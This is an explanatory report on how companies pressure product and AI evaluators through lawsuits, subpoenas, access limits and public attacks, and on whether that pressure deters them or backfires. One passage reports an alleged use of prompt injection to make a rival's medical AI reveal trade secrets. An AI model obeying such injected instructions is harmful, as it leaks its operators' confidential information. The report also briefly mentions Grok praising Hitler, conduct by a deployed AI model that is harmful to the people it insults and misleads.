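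1. On June 23, 2025, the FTC proposed to let the merger go ahead if the new company did not direct advertising according to publishers' political views.
2. Newsmax complained that this would still let Omnicom use NewsGuard. Its 14-page letter to the FTC in July named NewsGuard more than a dozen times.
3. On September 26 the FTC issued a final order that also covered services judging the "veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". It said it had made changes "in response to public comments".

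NewsGuard says that the only comments asking for such a change came from Newsmax and groups it funds. If so, Newsmax very probably influenced the order. The evidence that Newsmax caused the earlier demand for documents is weaker, because the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, may have acted without its encouragement. In November 2024 he had publicly accused NewsGuard of leading illegal boycotts, and the next month he called for an investigation.

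Asking the government to act is normally legal, and NewsGuard accepts that Newsmax had a constitutional right to lobby. Its First Amendment claim is therefore against the FTC. To win on retaliation, NewsGuard must show that its ratings are protected speech, that the FTC's actions would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the ratings caused those actions. Ferguson's statements may help NewsGuard. In an April 2025 interview, he said investigations "are expensive when applied to you even if we don't win".

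The FTC says it was investigating collusion among advertisers. If competing advertising companies did agree to boycott publishers, that could harm competition, and a shared list of banned sites could be relevant evidence. The agency also argued that the Global Disinformation Index, a British rating service that received a similar demand, was engaged in commercial activity rather than journalism when it sold clients a private list of risky websites. This may justify some questions about the service's dealings with advertisers, but it hardly justifies demanding nearly everything an evaluator has written since it was founded.

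NewsGuard sued in February 2026. The FTC dropped its demand on April 16, as it did for Media Matters and the British service. But the FTC's new settlement with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, bars them from directing advertisers' money using judgments about accuracy or journalistic standards unless an advertiser explicitly asks. NewsGuard argued that the settlement made the harm worse. Its lawyer told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (*FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*) that Judge Dabney Friedrich nevertheless refused a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard had not shown that it faced irreparable harm.

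NewsGuard appealed, and the judges heard its arguments on October 6, 2026. They asked its lawyer what harm the investigation and merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No decision is known. NewsGuard has reported losing one longtime client, which decided not to renew because of "recent developments that require us to take a more cautious approach".

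### The evidence on AI companies

No joint legal campaign by AI providers has come to light in the known disputes with evaluators. Midjourney suspended Reid Southen's account and OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, but nobody has shown that a second provider was involved in either case. Coordination could have gone unnoticed, since companies can discuss an evaluator privately and demand letters often stay secret.

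A letter signed by several providers would prove that they had acted together, but not that they had done anything wrong, because companies are free to rebut a bad benchmark jointly. A joint response would become pressure if the companies threatened to sue the evaluator or agreed to refuse it access. Using the same law firm would be weak evidence of an agreement, because large firms have many clients and must keep each client's information confidential. A trade association's letter would be better evidence, but some members may have opposed the association's decision, as AMTSO's case shows.

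OpenEvidence sued three competitors in 2025: Pathway Medical in February, and Doximity and Veracity Health in June. It accused Doximity of using impostor doctors to steal its trade secrets, and Pathway of using *prompt injection* to make its model reveal secrets. Prompt injection means typing instructions that trick a model into ignoring its original ones. Doximity denied the accusations and sued OpenEvidence, accusing it of making false claims to promote itself and lure away employees, according to Van Alstin's *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other in spat over medical AI*.

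Doximity bought Pathway in August 2025, and OpenEvidence dropped its separate suit against Pathway in October, planning to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence then settled with Veracity. In November, two rivals told a Massachusetts judge that OpenEvidence was using the courts for "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). These are competitors' accusations, and none is known to have been proved. Van Alstin describes alleged misinformation but no paid social media campaign.

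The feud makes it less likely that the two companies would secretly cooperate against researchers. Yet in 2026 their chief executives both said they would choose which studies got access to their products. Both companies want to avoid tests they consider unfair, which is enough to explain why their chief executives took the same position.

None of these suits targeted an evaluator, but similar claims could be made against one. OpenEvidence accused Veracity of breaking its terms of service to access its product and extract information. A researcher who tests whether the product resists prompt injection might have to type the same kinds of instructions as a competitor trying to steal its secrets.

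## Evidence that pressure deters evaluators

Pressure deters evaluators when they withdraw, soften or delay a result, or never run the test, because they fear the consequences rather than because they doubt the evidence. Lawyers use the term *chilling effect* when such fear stops people from lawful speech or research. Equinox's removal of the Nemesysco article is a fairly clear case of withdrawal. Princeton researchers withdrew an accepted paper on copy protection for music after a threat under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, then presented it at another conference a few months later. David DeWitt admitted that his group ran its later database benchmarks on only one system to avoid another fight, which is a rare example of tests that never happened.

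Most deterrence is harder to see. A laboratory that decides not to test a chatbot publishes nothing, and it may have lacked the time or money. A report softened under pressure can look just like one corrected for errors. NSS Labs apologized to CrowdStrike in 2019, and outsiders still cannot tell whether it was correcting a mistake or yielding to pressure. Sometimes even the researcher does not know whether pressure was the reason, because an employer or publisher made the decision.

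Surveys help, but they usually reach only people who are still in the field. Suppose companies threaten 100 evaluators, of whom 30 quit, 20 soften their results and 50 carry on as before. The threats affected half of them, but a later survey of the 70 who stayed would find that the threats had affected only 20, or 29%. Surveys can also overstate how common threats are, because people who have received a threat are more likely to answer questions about threats. This second bias does not correct for the missing answers of those who left.

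### What security researchers report

In a survey of security researchers, 60 percent cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a software flaw. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, ran the project behind the survey, which studied how people report such flaws. The survey was open in April 2016, according to Rapid7's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Handling Surveys* (2016). Nextgov's *What Hackers Want More Than Cash When They Report Bugs* (2016) reports 414 responses, about half of them from the United States.

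A researcher who is afraid to contact a company may keep quiet about a flaw or publish it without warning the company, so the 60% had not necessarily given up any research. In practice, 92% of the researchers generally coordinated with companies, and those who had done otherwise mostly blamed poor communication. Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation* quotes the NTIA's own conclusion that fear of legal action "is not a barrier per se", though it may change how researchers disclose what they find. The survey is therefore good evidence that legal threats make researchers less willing to deal with companies, but poor evidence of how many tests never took place. If an AI provider has a reputation for threats, the main effect might be that evaluators publish bad results without warning it first.

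Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*, asked more directly what people had done after a threat. They surveyed 112 people (90 security researchers and 22 journalists), whom they recruited through their own websites and social media between December 2025 and January 2026. The survey was about cybersecurity, not AI ratings, so it serves here as a comparison. Sixty-nine percent said they or their employer had faced a legal threat. After such a threat, 63% did not retract or change their work.

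Doe and Whittaker find that result encouraging, but a company's lawyer might also find it encouraging, because up to 37% of respondents did retract or change something. The hypothetical company in the discussion of demand letters needed only slightly more than a one-in-eight chance of success, so even half that rate would be enough. However, some respondents may have corrected real mistakes, and the figure does not separate full retractions from small edits.

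Legal threats also seem to have worked better than threats from criminals. Of the researchers whom criminals had threatened, some with death, 85% did not retract or change their findings. One researcher retracted after a legal threat but not after a criminal one. The comparison is rough, because only about 28 researchers had received criminal threats, but the respondents' comments suggest a reason for the difference. Some employers decided to retract to avoid risking a lawsuit. A researcher who delayed publication wrote, "I wouldn't have had support to keep going."

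Few of the threats led to a lawsuit. Among respondents who had faced legal threats, 69% reported a demand or letter, such as one from a law firm, but only 8% reported a lawsuit. The rate per threat was probably lower, because 42% of those who gave a number had received three or more threats. But some people may have avoided a lawsuit by giving in, so the risk for an evaluator who refuses could be higher than 8%.

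Forty-four percent of all respondents said that fear of threats had affected their work. That figure includes threats from criminals as well as companies, so it does not show how often companies deter researchers. One security researcher who had received legal demands and a subpoena wrote, "I do not submit anything with my name on it now." An evaluator who published anonymously would be safer but less credible, because readers could not check for conflicts of interest.

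### AI auditors and other technology researchers

The best evidence on people who test AI comes from interviews. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build auditing tools, at companies, universities, government agencies, nonprofits and news organizations. They recruited participants mainly through their own professional networks. The interviews covered tools and obstacles, and some of the outside auditors worried about retaliation for collecting data without a company's permission.

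One journalist called the amount of legal work needed to launch a single tool "insane". An auditor at a nonprofit said that companies had not always taken legal action, but that everyone knew of attacks on researchers, and expected more "as soon as our work becomes threatening enough". The auditor also said that some organizations hired outside auditors partly to pass the legal liability to them.

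Ojewale and colleagues give an example from a social network rather than an AI company. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a tool that collected data from volunteers. Facebook first suggested that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, and dropped that claim only after the agency called it inaccurate. Longpre and colleagues collected reports of account bans at AI companies, which give today's testers a similar reason to be careful.

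These interviews show that fear makes audits slower and more expensive. They do not show how many audits people abandoned, and the sample contains few people who might have left the field because of a threat. They also suggest that companies can influence results without threatening anyone, by choosing who gets access. Another nonprofit auditor said that the only people companies let in "are usually the people who are willing to say nice things". If that is right, a critical researcher may never be threatened because a friendlier one got the access. OpenEvidence's plan to grant API access "case by case" could have this effect even if the company never intended it.

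Research on social media platforms has similar problems, but the main cause seems to be a lack of data. In *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), an interview study, many platform researchers worried that important work was not being done because companies no longer gave them official access. The usual alternative is scraping, or collecting public pages with a program. Some researchers avoided it because they considered it unreliable, and one pointed out that platforms could block scrapers or sue. If a researcher gave up scraping for both reasons, it would be hard to say whether pressure had deterred them.

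*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that researchers who use both scraping and a company's API may hesitate to publish scraped data for fear of losing access to the API. This argument is plausible, and it would apply equally to a laboratory that needs OpenAI's API for many other projects. But it is based on researchers' incentives rather than on any measurement of what they have held back.

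Funding may be a bigger obstacle than either. According to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*, which describes a 2025 report, 85% of researchers called funding their most significant challenge, 60% faced barriers to essential data and nearly 70% reported safety or security threats. The coalition blames both political actors and the technology industry for retaliation, so the figure for threats does not measure pressure from companies alone. Because the coalition campaigns against such retaliation, its finding that funding came first is more credible.

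The effects of fear and lack of money are hard to separate, though. A group with no savings is easier to frighten with a lawsuit, and pressure can make a group poorer, as when insurers refused to cover the Midas Project. A researcher who names funding as the biggest problem may be short of money partly because of legal bills.

### An experiment with imagined threats

Hypothetical questions can separate the effect of a legal threat from those of money and access. In a survey published in 2017, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney asked American internet users how they would react to situations including a new law against cyberbullying, government surveillance, and a personal legal notice about something they had posted. The personal notice and government surveillance had the strongest chilling effects. People also expected to be more cautious if someone else in their social network received the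 notice.

It is unclear how far this applies to professional evaluators. An evaluator who deletes a grade loses credibility, whereas most people lose very little by deleting a post. Evaluators are also more likely to get legal advice, and 73% of the threatened respondents in Doe and Whittaker's survey had consulted a lawyer. But their employers may give in on their behalf, and a company has more reason to sue over a widely read rating than over an ordinary post. Penney's finding about threats to other people probably applies best to evaluators, since the auditor who mentioned attacks that everyone knows about was describing much the same thing.

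### The ADL's AI Index and Grok's last place

On January 28, 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) published its AI Index, which rates how well six models recognize and counter antisemitic and extremist ideas. ADL researchers had held more than 25,000 chats with the models between August and October 2025. Swindle's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* gives the scores out of 100: Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21.

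ADL's press release, *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), praised Claude at length and gave its score. It listed Grok among the models tested but did not mention that Grok had come last.

The ADL may have been afraid of Musk. He had threatened to sue it in 2023, blaming it for X's lost advertising. In late September 2025, while the tests for the index were under way, he attacked the ADL's Glossary of Extremism and Hate, an online guide with more than 1,000 entries. After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated, Musk and other conservatives had objected to the entry on Kirk's organization, Turning Point USA. Musk then called the ADL "a hate group", and the next day the ADL removed the whole glossary, according to JTA's *ADL deletes 'Glossary of Extremism and Hate' amid flurry of right-wing criticism* (2025).

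The ADL explained that a growing number of entries were outdated and that people had deliberately misrepresented other entries. In *The ADL Tried to Appease MAGA* (Jewish Currents, 2025), a former employee said that staff had been responsible for keeping the glossary current and had added to it regularly. On October 1, the ADL also deleted a separate, longer page on Turning Point USA but left up similar pages on other groups. Outdated glossary entries would not explain why it deleted that page and kept the others, so the criticism very probably had some effect.

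Musk may not have caused the removal alone, since lawmakers and Donald Trump Jr. had also demanded changes to the entry. Jewish Currents describes a shift at the ADL, over several years, from general civil rights work toward opposing pro-Palestinian activism, which may have made the ADL more willing to give up the glossary. The case is only a comparison, because the glossary did not rate AI products. The concession also did not end the attacks. On the day the longer page came down, the FBI director announced that the bureau was cutting its ties with the ADL.

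The silence about Grok is more noticeable because the ADL had no general rule against naming the lowest scorer. An earlier press release, *Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias Found in Leading AI Models* (2025), named Meta's Llama as the worst of the four models the ADL tested in March 2025, which did not include Grok.

But the 2026 release did not criticize any model by name, including Llama, which came second to last. The ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, said he hoped the index would be a "roadmap for AI companies", and an organization with that aim might well choose to publicize the best example. The ADL also left Grok's result easy to find. It published the score in the index itself, and Tom's Guide ran an article headlined *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*.

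The ADL's other statements about Grok also suggest that fear alone doesn't explain its conduct. In March 2026 its researchers tested Grok again, along with three other chatbots, on questions in English and Persian, though they could easily have avoided Musk by leaving Grok out. They reported that Grok had cited a Star Trek fan account and an account that seemed to impersonate Iran's Ayatollah, according to The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* (2026). The ADL had also called Grok's behavior "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic, plain and simple" when Grok praised Hitler on X in July 2025, but that was before the attack on the glossary, so it shows little about whether the ADL was afraid in January 2026.

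Neither Swindle nor Tom's Guide quotes a response from xAI to the index, and xAI is not known to have threatened the ADL over it. Leaving Grok's name out could reflect caution, a wish to encourage companies or an ordinary decision about publicity. An earlier draft that named Grok, along with a message explaining why someone removed the name, would be real evidence of fear. Even then, the ADL would have softened only its publicity, not its result.

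### Why NSS Labs closed

NSS Labs, the security tester that fought CrowdStrike in court, closed on October 15, 2020, less than a year after it dropped its antitrust suit. Lorek reported on the local news site Silicon Hills News that more than 40 people lost their jobs. The evidence suggests that NSS Labs closed mainly because of financial trouble, rather than because companies drove a critic out of business.

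NSS blamed the pandemic for its shutdown. Its founder, Bob Walder, doubted this, since staff can test security products remotely and the company had received a federal pandemic loan of between $1 million and $2 million in April 2020. The drop in the value of its shares suggests that the trouble started before the pandemic. A private equity firm, Consecutive, bought NSS in the fall of 2019. Walder told Dark Reading, in *NSS Labs' Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions* (2020), that the deal had cut the value of his remaining stake from at least $290,000 to $4.03. A former employee said that NSS had been "running out of cash", according to TechTarget's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* (2020).

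Former staff gave several reasons for the shortage. NSS had raised $16 million from investors in 2016 and was under pressure to sell a security monitoring platform, which few large customers wanted. Vikram Phatak, its chief executive until 2018, said it was a mistake to bring in venture capital for that product. On the closure, Phatak said he had heard of "internal strife" at Consecutive, and a former employee said that Consecutive's own funding had run out.

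The legal disputes probably made matters worse. Some former employees told TechTarget that the antitrust suit had been unwinnable and had likely cost a lot, although they did not know how much. NSS had chosen to file that suit, but it also had to defend itself against CrowdStrike for more than two years. The disputes may also have put off new investors, though none of the former staff said so. CrowdStrike's suit did not stop NSS from testing. CyberRatings.org, which later acquired NSS's *Research Library* and made it free, has NSS reports from as late as 2020.

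The most worrying explanation for AI evaluators concerns NSS's customers. One former employee told Dark Reading that most of its revenue came from the companies whose products it tested, and that some of them had lost faith in the service because they found it opaque and unreliable. They may have been right, given the configuration error that NSS admitted in 2019. But a company that disliked its grade could have made the same complaint and left, and outsiders could not have known which was the real reason. Gray Swan, which also sells tests to the developers it rates, could face the same problem.

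Phatak thought a successor to NSS could succeed if it served the businesses that buy security products. Others expected the research organization MITRE to take over much of the work. MITRE publishes its evaluations for free, but participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can stay out.

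## Evidence that pressure brings more scrutiny

A company that attacks a rating can cause more people to read it. An attempt to suppress or discredit a result *backfires* when it brings the result more attention or testing. In the best-known example, which did not involve a rating, the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million in February 2003 because his online archive of the California coast included a picture of her house. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) reports that people had downloaded the picture only six times before the lawsuit, including two downloads by her lawyers, and more than 420,000 times in the month after the suit became news. Writers now call this kind of backfire the Streisand effect. A court dismissed the suit in December 2003.

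### How an attack draws attention

A threat or an insult often makes a better news story than a test result. When OpenEvidence attacked the NYU study, AusDoc, an Australian news site for doctors, put the attack in the headline of its article, *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. The article also reported that general chatbots had outperformed OpenEvidence, which some readers might otherwise never have heard.

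When a company attacks a paper, scientists who would otherwise have ignored it may defend its authors if they think the attack is unfair. Their support makes the result more credible.

Disputing a test can lead to a second one. After critics objected that the Stanford study of legal tools had tested the wrong Thomson Reuters product, the company let the researchers test the right one, which did worse than the first.

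Regulators may also take an interest in a product if its maker seems to be hiding something. The evidence for this is weaker, because regulators have often started investigating before the company put pressure on the evaluator. For example, federal regulators began investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software in 2021, a year before Tesla sent its letter to the Dawn Project.

*Exploring the Streisand Effect*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three reasons why trying to suppress information draws attention to it: the attempt is interesting in itself, it suggests that the information is worth knowing, and it makes people angry. The political scientist Margaret Roberts similarly said in an interview with Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that when people can see censorship, they conclude that someone has something to hide. But a company's attack on a product rating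 is weak evidence that the rating is right, because the company has reason to attack a false rating as well as a true one.

### What studies of censorship have measured

Streisand's case is famous because it was extreme, so it is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Book Bans in American Libraries*, measured the effect for the 25 books that American schools and public libraries had banned most often. They compared the change in each book's library loans after a ban with the change for similar books that had not faced bans. Bans increased loans by about 12% on average, relative to the similar books. Loans rose by 11.2% even in states without any bans.

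The whole increase came from books by less famous authors, and books that got more attention on Twitter gained more. By analogy, an unknown laboratory might gain more readers from a company's attack than a well-known evaluator would. But libraries had banned each of these books more than five times, and the bans made national news. The study cannot show what happens when one library quietly removes one book, which is closer to a company sending an evaluator a private letter.

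The extra attention may not last. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) studied Kiwi Farms, an internet forum notorious for harassment, after the security company Cloudflare stopped protecting it in September 2022. Worldwide search interest in the forum rose sevenfold and traffic to its six main web addresses doubled, but only for a few days. Reporters can cover a disputed benchmark in that time, but another laboratory would need longer to repeat it.

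Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found a different kind of backfire. China blocked Instagram without warning on September 29, 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts from that September and October tagged with a location in mainland China. An average of 6,368 people in the sample posted each day before the block and 3,376 afterward, a drop of 47%. The block made Instagram less popular, so it did not produce a Streisand effect.

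But people who stayed on Instagram needed a virtual private network (VPN), software that gets around such blocks. One VPN app went from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth in one day. A VPN also opens every other blocked site, and many of the new users went on to join Twitter and Facebook and to read forbidden political pages on Wikipedia. Hobbs and Roberts call this a *gateway effect*. It can happen even if people aren't angry at the censor, as long as they want to keep a habit that the block interrupts.

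Pressure may also have led to more scrutiny from AI researchers. Some who feared losing their accounts switched to models they could run on their own computers, and anyone who learns to do that can test many other models without a company's permission. Nobody has measured how much extra testing this has produced.

All of these studies concern censorship or the removal of a website, not product ratings. Instagram's users noticed immediately when it disappeared, but buyers will not notice if an evaluator never publishes a benchmark. Borrowing a banned book is also much easier than repeating a test. Hobbs and Roberts also warn that censorship will not always backfire. *Censorship is Futile* (2014), which looked for the Streisand effect in Pakistan and Turkey, concedes that the effect is "by no means a panacea".

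### How censors avoid a backfire

Jansen and Martin argue that a backfire depends largely on how the censor and its opponents behave. They list five tactics that powerful people and organizations use to limit outrage. Companies' disputes with evaluators and critics offer a rough parallel to each:

- **Hiding the act:** sending a private demand letter, or settling on confidential terms
- **Devaluing the target:** accusing researchers of dishonesty, as OpenEvidence did
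- **Reinterpreting events:** calling a broad subpoena "routine", as OpenAI did
- **Using official channels:** asking a journal or a court to act, so that the outcome looks fair
- **Intimidating or rewarding people:** threatening a lawsuit, or giving friendly researchers better access

A company may do some of these things for good reasons. For example, a journal is the right place to report an error in a paper. Hiding the pressure is probably the most effective tactic, because people cannot object to something they have not heard about.

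In 2009, the commodity trading company Trafigura obtained a court order that stopped the press from reporting a question in the British Parliament about toxic waste, and even from mentioning the order. *The Guardian* reported only that there was something it could not report. Twitter users worked out what it was overnight, and Trafigura gave up by midday. By contrast, a 1996 book about Echelon, a secret surveillance system run by five governments, reached only a small audience. Most people knew nothing about such programs until Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

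Jansen and Martin call cases like Echelon "layered censorship", in which specialists know the facts and most other people don't. Nemesysco's dispute with two phonetics professors ended similarly. Experts could have read the professors' article before the publisher took it down, but a local council considering the company's lie detector afterwards would have found only the abstract.

Jansen and Martin advise people facing censorship to do the opposite of each tactic: expose the act, defend the target's reputation, explain why the act is unjust, seek public support and refuse to give in. Dan O'Dowd did most of this when he released Tesla's letter. Jansen and Martin also advise against relying on official channels. That advice seems too strong for American evaluators, since judges refused CrowdStrike's request to block a report and dismissed X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital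 Hate (CCDH).

### Amazon and the 2019 face recognition audit

Amazon's dispute over Rekognition, its face recognition service, shows how other scientists can defend an evaluator. The dispute began with *Gender Shades*, an audit of other companies' software that Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru published in February 2018. It tested how often software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ misjudged people's gender from photographs. All three companies' software did worst on darker-skinned women.

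Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the three companies again, along with Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, using the same photographs of members of parliament. Amazon's software was wrong for 8.66% of all faces and 31.37% of darker-skinned women. It made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, according to FedScoop's *Study finds biases in Amazon Rekognition's facial analysis tool*. Kairos's software was wrong for 6.60% of all faces and 22.50% of darker-skinned women.

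Two Amazon executives, Matt Wood and Michael Punke, responded in blog posts. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reports that the company called the research "misleading" and said it drew "false conclusions". Wood objected that guessing a person's gender is different from matching a face to an identity, which is what police use Rekognition for. He also said the researchers had not used the latest version or the settings Amazon recommended to police.

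The first objection was partly right, because software can be bad at guessing gender and still be good at matching faces, and the audit measured only how well it guessed gender. But Amazon sold the gender feature too, so that feature's failures also mattered. Buolamwini replied publicly that if one of a company's face products was biased, its others probably had problems as well. That was a good reason to test the other products, but it didn't prove they had problems.

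Amazon disputed the result but did not threaten the researchers or demand a retraction. Its posts were closer to a harsh rebuttal than to pressure, so this case serves as a comparison.

In the spring of 2019, 26 AI researchers responded to the posts with an open letter that defended the audit and called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, they included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business. Employees of Google, Microsoft and Facebook also signed, and the number of signatures later grew to about 45.

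Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition* reports that the letter called Wood and Punke's response "disappointing". The letter is good evidence that the response backfired, because the signers named the posts they were answering. The letter also gave the audit a second round of news coverage about two months after its release, and many of the reports repeated the 31% error rate.

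It is much harder to show that Amazon's posts caused anything that happened later. The campaign against selling Rekognition to police had started before the audit. Newsweek's *Amazon Staff Demand Jeff Bezos Stop Selling Face-Scanning Tech to Police* describes a protest by Amazon workers, which followed the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) May 2018 report on those sales. Congress was also interested. In written testimony to a House committee in June 2019, Buolamwini (2019) cited both that audit and the earlier one, which had not covered Amazon.

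In August 2019, after Amazon's posts, the ACLU of Northern California ran photographs of the state's 120 legislators through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 26 of them to arrest photographs. But the ACLU had done a similar test with members of Congress in July 2018, so it might have done this one even without the posts.

On June 10, 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced that it would stop police from using Rekognition for a year. It extended the ban indefinitely in 2021. The timing suggests that the protests mattered more than the dispute with Buolamwini. IBM left the general face recognition business two days before Amazon's announcement, and Microsoft refused to sell the technology to American police the day after it, though neither company had fought the auditors as Amazon had.

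### Being audited and attacking the auditor

The audit also contains evidence that publishing bad results can lead companies to improve. IBM, Microsoft and Face++ all released new versions of their software within seven months of the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The open letter's signers, in defending the second audit, pointed out that IBM and Microsoft had reproduced the original findings and used them to improve their systems, according to BloombergQuint's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner*.

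The three companies from the first audit now had lower overall error rates than Amazon and Kairos, which suggests that being named had helped. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs in 2018, so they might have improved just as much from a worse starting point. The three companies could also have tuned their software to these photographs.

None of this evidence shows what effect attacking an auditor has. The best available comparison is between Amazon and Kairos, because both were audited for the first time in the same study and both did poorly. The scientists directed their letter only at Amazon. But Amazon was far larger and its sales to police were already controversial, so it would probably have attracted more criticism even if it had said nothing. A proper study would take companies of similar size with similar results and compare the number of articles and tests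 that followed for those that attacked the evaluator and those that did not.

### The cases compared

Some cases in the table did not involve AI or a test result. "None known" means no later test is known to have resulted from the dispute.

| Case | Tactic | Did the result stay public? | Did new tests follow? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle and David DeWitt, 1980s | Reported call for his dismissal; ban on publishing benchmarks | Yes | Yes, by database companies | Companies wanted to advertise good scores |
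| Nemesysco, 2008 | Demand letter to the publisher | Only the abstract | None known | The publisher agreed that Nemesysco should have had a chance to comment |
| CrowdStrike and NSS Labs, 2017 | Lawsuit to block a report | Yes, but NSS later apologized | None known | NSS may have found a real mistake |
| Amazon, 2019 | Public criticism | Yes | Yes, by the ACLU | The ACLU had tested Rekognition before |
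| Tesla and the Dawn Project, 2022 | Demand letter | Yes | Yes, by Tesla fans | The fans were responding to the video |
| AudioEye and Adrian Roselli, 2022 | Demand letters, then a lawsuit | No, he deleted three tweets | None known | None likely, since he still thought the tweets accurate |
| X and CCDH, 2023 | Lawsuit for damages | Yes | None known | Elon Musk's disputes attract coverage anyway |
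| X and Media Matters, 2023 | Lawsuits in three countries | Yes | None known | Government investigations added to the attention |
| Midjourney and Reid Southen, 2024 | Suspended accounts | Yes | None known | Midjourney may have been enforcing its copyright rules |
| Thomson Reuters, 2024 | Refused access | Yes | Yes, with a worse result | Critics wanted a fairer comparison |
| OpenAI and seven nonprofits, 2025 | Subpoenas | Yes, including the Midas Project's report | Not applicable | The Musk lawsuit was already news |
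| Musk and the Anti-Defamation League, 2025 | Public attack on its glossary of extremism | No | Not applicable | Politicians had complained too |
| OpenEvidence, 2026 | Accusations and a retraction request | Yes | Yes, including one it requested | Other researchers had already begun |

The result stayed fully public in ten of the 13 cases and new tests followed in five, so pressure doesn't always silence evaluators. But in each of those five, something other than pressure could plausibly explain at least some of the new testing. The Thomson Reuters case has the most direct link between a company's conduct and a worse result, though the company had refused access before there was any result to attack.

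The OpenEvidence dispute cannot have caused NOHARM, the Stanford-led test of medical AI, because the study came first. Wu and colleagues posted the first version, which covered 31 models and 100 cases, in December 2025, and PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* described it in January 2026. The dispute may have affected the revised version, which rated OpenEvidence and came out in July 2026, a month after the company attacked the NYU study.

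Other research on OpenEvidence also began for unrelated reasons. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined how the product judged the urgency of patients' problems. They did so because an earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health underestimated many emergencies. Competitors can also publicize a poor result. AMBOSS (2026) advertised that its tool had surpassed OpenEvidence in NOHARM, and it would have had the same reason to do so even if OpenEvidence had never criticized anyone.

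### Why the public record exaggerates backfires

Suppose companies send 100 demand letters to evaluators. Ten become public, and all ten backfire. Anyone who studies only the public letters will find a backfire rate of 100%, but if none of the 90 private letters backfires, the true rate is 10%.

If 40 of the private letters persuade an evaluator to withdraw or soften a result and the other 50 have no effect, pressure has worked four times as often as it has backfired, but the public has seen none of the successes. Jansen and Martin acknowledge that studying only backfires leaves "no control group".

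Sending the letters could still be profitable. The hypothetical company in the discussion of demand letters spent $3,000 on a letter and stood to gain $24,000 if a bad grade disappeared. At those rates, 100 letters would cost $300,000 and the 40 successes would be worth $960,000. The companies would lose money overall only if the ten backfires cost more than $66,000 each on average.

The example's figures are invented, but people do often give in quietly. In another survey by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, only 34% of 1,296 respondents said they would challenge a removal of their online content that they believed was a mistake, according to Stanford CIS (2021). Professional evaluators may be more willing to fight. Some private letters may also backfire without anyone noticing, for example if an angry laboratory tests more of the company's products without mentioning the letter. The true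 rate of backfiring in the example would then be above 10%.

A better method is to start with every critical report and count how companies responded. Nobody has done this for AI ratings, but *Responding to Activist Short Sellers* (Brendel and Ryans, 2021) did it for activist short sellers, who publish research arguing that a company's shares are overpriced after betting that the price will fall. The comparison is useful even though most evaluators, unlike short sellers, don't profit when the company they criticize suffers.

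Brendel and Ryans collected 351 such reports from 1996 to 2018. The companies responded publicly to 31% of them. They denied the claims in 28% of cases and sued or threatened to sue in 6%. Companies that stayed silent later had fewer serious problems, such as removal from a stock exchange, but this may be because companies already in trouble were more likely to respond. Among companies whose share prices had fallen most, 52% responded, compared with 24% of the rest.

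Companies that fight short sellers also tend to do badly afterward. In *Go Down Fighting*, Lamont studied 266 companies that had threatened, accused or acted against short sellers. Over the following year, their shares trailed the market by about 2% a month. Lamont argues that such fights make it harder to bet against a company, which keeps its share price too high for a while before it falls. He does not attribute the fall to a public backlash. He found his cases through news reports and press releases, so he would have missed private threats.

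Grizzly Research's *Defamation Lawsuits Against Activist Short Sellers* reports that 24 of the 906 companies targeted between 2018 and August 2025 sued, and that the shares of all 24 then did worse than the American stock market. Grizzly is a short seller and was sued in three of these cases, so it has an interest in making such lawsuits look desperate. Even if its figures are right, the reason may be that companies with serious problems are more likely to sue.

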